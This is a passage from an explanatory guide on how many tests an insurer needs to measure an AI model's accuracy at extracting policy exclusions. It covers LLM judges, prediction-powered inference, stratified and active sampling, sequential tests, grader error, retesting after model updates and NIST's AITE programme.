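The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the proxy scores and the true grades. If staff mark n of N policies and the method gives the proxy the best weight, the results are worth

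n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

ordinary tests. This is the effective sample size, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines as the number of fully marked items that would give an equally narrow interval without the proxy.

With a correlation of 0.7 and a very large number of unmarked policies, the insurer needs 51% as many marked policies, or 100 instead of 196. With 1,000 policies in total, it needs 111. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that adding cheap grades helps only up to a point. For a study that would otherwise need 100 human reviews, doubling the cheap grades from 200 to 400 cuts the number of reviews needed from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if ρ² is 0.1.

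How often a judge agrees with staff is a poor guide to this saving. If the model is right 85% of the time, a judge that passes every output agrees with staff 85% of the time but provides no information. With the same model, a judge that passes 95% of the right extractions and 30% of the wrong ones agrees with staff 91% of the time. Its correlation with their grades is 0.65, which reduces the number of tests needed from 196 to about 112.

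Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge's agreement with the true grades is no higher than the model's success rate on the task, ρ² is at most 0.5, so no unbiased method of this kind can save more than half the marking. In their experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the best possible saving was usually below that limit. It exceeded half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

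The limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The insurer's task only partly meets this condition. A judge can easily check whether a quoted passage is an exclusion, but noticing a missed exclusion requires reading the whole policy, which is about as hard as the original task.

In Arawjo's simulations, a proxy with a ρ² of 0.4 made each human grade worth about 1.5 grades, but below 0.2 the gain was too small to justify using a judge. An assessor whose predictions correlate at 0.4 with the results has a ρ² of only 0.16, which falls below that threshold. Arawjo also recommends marking at least 30 items, with 15 as an absolute minimum, because the correction is unreliable in very small samples. The method requires staff to choose the marked policies at random and not to use the same ones to improve the judge's instructions.

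The insurer can also use older models' results on the same policies as proxy scores, through the AIPW correction. Zhang and colleagues found a modest gain for stronger new models, enough to cut the insurer's 196 tests to about 150.

### Choosing which policies to test

The insurer can also use stratified sampling, which relies on what it knows about the policies before marking any. It divides them into groups, draws a random sample from each and weights the results by each group's share of its work. This removes the risk that a sample happens to contain too many easy policies.

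The gain depends on how much the groups differ. The model's scores on the insurer's three categories ranged from 95% on standard policies to 60% on bespoke ones, and sampling in proportion to the mix of work reduces the variance of the estimate by 9%. Shifting tests toward the categories where results vary more, to about 10 standard, 31 amended and 59 bespoke policies out of every 100, reduces it by another 6% or so.

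Grouping items by a judge's score can work much better. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* on three collections of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. Each time, they divided the items into ten bands by score and marked a quarter of the items, sampling each band in proportion to its size. Without the bands, the squared error was 1.07 to 2.96 times as high.

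Once they had used the scores in this way, even the best linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Stratification and prediction-powered inference use the same information, so a deployer can't add their benefits together. If the judge only passes or fails each output, sampling passed and failed outputs in proportion to their numbers helps about as much as the correction and is easier to explain to colleagues.

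Concentrating tests where the judge's scores suggest more uncertainty was riskier. It cut the squared error by 49.5% for one question-answering system but raised it by 71.7% for another. In the second case, the judge rated the answers in the top band as almost certainly right, so the method tested only five of them instead of 25. Only 77% of the answers in that band were right. The insurer would have the same problem if its judge were confident about policies in which both models had missed an exclusion.

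Active testing also chooses the most informative items. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a smaller model ten times on each item, grouped items by how much its answers differed in meaning, and then tested more items from the groups with less consistent answers. On four benchmarks with clear right answers, this needed an average of 22.9% less marking than random sampling, which would cut 196 tests to about 151. Older methods that gave each item its own sampling probability did no better than random sampling, because a few items with very large weights could dominate the estimate.

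The newer method also limits the harm from a misleading signal by sampling the least consistent group at no more than 1.7 times the rate of the most consistent one. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) adds a running estimate of how well active testing is working, which a deployer could use to decide when to return to random sampling.

Given these results, sampling each band in proportion to its size is a sensible default, as Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend. When they used early results to decide where to test next, their ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

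### Stopping early

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* points out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance. A deployer who wants to check results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear therefore can't rely on one. If the insurer calculates a 95% interval after every 20 policies, up to 200, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true rate. An insurer that stops at the first favourable interval will therefore approve unsuitable models too often.

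Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s. To choose between a true rate of 85% and one of only 75%, the insurer keeps a running ratio that starts at 1:

1. After each success, multiply the ratio by 0.85 / 0.75, or 1.133.
2. After each failure, multiply it by 0.15 / 0.25, or 0.6.
3. Approve the model if the ratio reaches 20, and stop without approval if it drops to 0.2.

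The ratio measures how much more likely the results are if the true rate is 85% than if it is 75%. If the true rate is 75%, the ratio's expected value stays at 1 however long the test runs, so the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The insurer can therefore check the ratio after each policy without raising the risk of a wrong approval above 5%. By the same argument, the chance of rejecting a model with a true rate of 85% is at most 20%.

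This takes about 70 tests on average if the true rate is 85%, and between 40 and 50 if it is 75%. A fixed-size procedure with the same error rates takes 103. The drawback of not fixing the size is that nobody knows in advance how many tests a particular run will need.

After 14 successes and 6 failures, the insurer's ratio is 0.27. One more failure would bring it to 0.16 and end the test.

### More policies or more runs

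The insurer could also run each policy several times. With n policies and k runs of each, the variance of the average is

(between-question variance + within-question variance / k) / n.

More runs per question reduce only the within-question part of the variance. If that part is about 26% of the total, as it was for the median model in the programming study by Zhou and colleagues, the insurer would still need about 145 policies instead of 196, even with unlimited runs.

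The cheapest number of runs per policy is about

k = √( (cost of a new policy / cost of another run) × (within-question variance / between-question variance) ).

Adding a policy here means finding the right answers, and adding a run includes marking its output. If a new policy takes five times as much work as another run, k is 1.3, so one run is best. If it takes 20 times as much, k is 2.7. Repeated runs are more useful for agents, whose results on one assignment vary more. If the two variances were equal, two runs would be worthwhile when a new policy took five times as much work as another run.

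### Errors by the grader

These calculations treat the grades as correct. If a grader passes a share a of the right outputs and a share b of the wrong ones, then

observed pass rate = a p + b (1 − p), so p = (observed pass rate − b) / (a − b).

The judge that passes 95% of right extractions and 30% of wrong ones gives a model with a true rate of 85% an observed rate of about 85%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But a model with a true rate of 70% gets an observed rate of 75.5%, just above the insurer's requirement. A judge that looks unbiased on one model can therefore overestimate a weaker one. Grading more outputs with the same judge would not reduce this error.

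*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that builds these two rates into the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output. The rates are hard to measure from a small test. The insurer's first test had only six failures, so an estimate of b would have a standard error of about 19 points, which alone would add about 9 points to the standard error of p. Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the rates separately, because it needs only the average difference between the judge's grades and the staff's.

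Judge scores need the correction even when the judge agrees closely with human markers. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality and counted how often uncorrected judge scores showed a significant difference. In one case with right-or-wrong grades, the judge and the human markers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a level of agreement beyond chance often described as "almost perfect". About 37% of the comparisons still gave a false positive, instead of the intended 5%.

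Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026). If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.3, 32 judges would be worth only about three independent ones.

Staff make errors too, and these matter most when the required reliability is high. If staff wrongly fail 1% of correct outputs, even a perfect model has only a 5% chance of completing 299 tests without a recorded failure, so someone should recheck every failure. Wrongly passed outputs are harder to find. If staff miss a fifth of the model's errors, showing that the success rate exceeds 99% takes 373 tests instead of 299.

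The insurer can estimate its staff's marking errors by having two people mark some of the same outputs independently. Where they disagree because the policy is ambiguous, the insurer needs a rule for what counts as right before it can measure a success rate.

### Retesting after an update

When the supplier updates the model, the insurer should run the new version on the policies it has already marked. It already has the right answers for these policies, and an unchanged output keeps its grade, so staff need to look only at the outputs that changed.

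Comparing two versions on the same policies is also more precise than testing each on a separate sample, because the policies' difficulty cancels out. If the new version fixes a share f of the results and breaks a share g, the variance of the difference in success rates is

( f + g − (f − g)² ) / n.

Suppose the update lowers the success rate from 85% to 80% by fixing 2.5% of the results and breaking 7.5%. The insurer needs about 306 policies to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, if it runs both versions on every policy. If it tests each version on a separate sample, it needs about 900 policies per version.

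Even if the insurer cannot rerun the old tests, their results are prior evidence about the new version, like a headline score. If updates typically change the success rate on a task by about 3 points, 200 old tests with an 85% success rate provide about as much evidence as 83 new ones.

If the insurer reuses the same policies and staff repeatedly adjust the prompt to correct failures on them, the model's score will rise more on those policies than on new ones. The insurer should add some new policies at each retest and compare the model's scores on the two groups.

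### Testing by NIST

Some deployers may be able to have an outside body run the tests. Through its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, NIST invites organisations to submit an original dataset that others cannot access, with a meaningful task to perform on it (NIST, 2026). In return, they receive careful measurements of how well leading models do that task. Keeping the data private also reduces the risk of leaks.

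The programme began with three tests and the results of one model, and its first phase will accept very few more tests. According to NIST's announcement, the first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes eventually to cover hundreds of tasks and datasets.

NIST's *FAQs* say that submitted data will be protected under the US government's rules for controlled but unclassified information, while the results will be public. They also warn against expecting results on the programme's tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. The insurer would therefore learn much more by contributing its own policies than by reading the results for someone else's. It would still have to choose a representative sample and probably supply the right answers.

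### The insurer's plan

The table gives the number of tests for the decisions an insurer is most likely to face:

| Required reliability | Prior evidence | Local tests |
|---|---|---|
| About 85%, measured to within 5 points | None that applies | 196 |
| About 85%, measured to within 5 points | Headline score, tau of 10 points | 183 |
| About 85%, measured to within 5 points | Headline score, tau of 10 points, and a judge with a correlation of 0.7 | About 93, plus many cheap grades |
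| About 85%, measured to within 5 points | Headline score, tau of 3 points | 54 |
| Above 75%, if the true rate is 85% | None that applies | 103, or about 70 on average with early stopping |
| Above 95% | Rarely enough to count | 59 with no failures, or 93 with at most one |
| Above 99% | Rarely enough to count | 299 with no failures, or 473 with at most one |
| Above 99.9% | Rarely enough to count | 2,995 with no failures, or about 4,740 with at most one |

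Suppose the insurer requires 75% if staff will review the extractions, and 95% if they will not. Its plan could go as follows:

1. **Set the rules.** Before testing, the insurer writes down what counts as a right extraction, fixes the prompt and chooses the limits of 20 and 0.2 for the sequential test. It will check the ratio after every 20 policies.
2. **Test a first sample.** It draws 4 standard, 6 amended and 10 bespoke policies at random, matching its mix of work. The model gets 14 right. The ratio is 0.27, so testing continues.
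3. **Test a second sample.** The model gets 15 of the next 20 right, for a total of 29 out of 40, or 72.5%. The ratio falls to 0.14, and the insurer stops without approving the model for all policies.
4. **Look at the categories.** The model got all 8 standard policies right, 9 of the 12 amended ones and 12 of the 20 bespoke ones. It might be good enough to handle standard policies without review.
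5. **Test that idea on new policies.** The insurer draws 93 fresh standard policies and decides in advance to allow one failure. If the model gets at least 92 right, the insurer can be 95% confident that its success rate on standard policies exceeds 95%.

The true rate could still be 75% or higher even if testing stops at the third step. The Wilson interval for 29 successes in 40 tests is 57% to 84%, and counting the headline score as 13 more tests raises the estimate to about 76%. The insurer could reasonably pay for more tests if approval for all policies would be very valuable, but it would have to plan them as a new round of testing with its own error rate.

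The fifth step uses new policies because the insurer singled out the standard category only after seeing its results. The best-scoring of three categories is likely to look better than it is. Eight successes in a row are also weak evidence, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would get eight out of eight 17% of the time.

If the true rate on standard policies is 99%, the model has a 76% chance of passing the fifth step. Suppose it gets 92 of the 93 right. The insurer can then let it extract exclusions from standard policies, a fifth of the work, while staff keep handling the rest. The insurer needed 133 marked policies to reach that decision. After each update, it can run the new version on the same 93 standard policies and on some new ones. If the success rate has fallen to 95%, the new version has about a 95% chance of failing on two or more of 93 policies.
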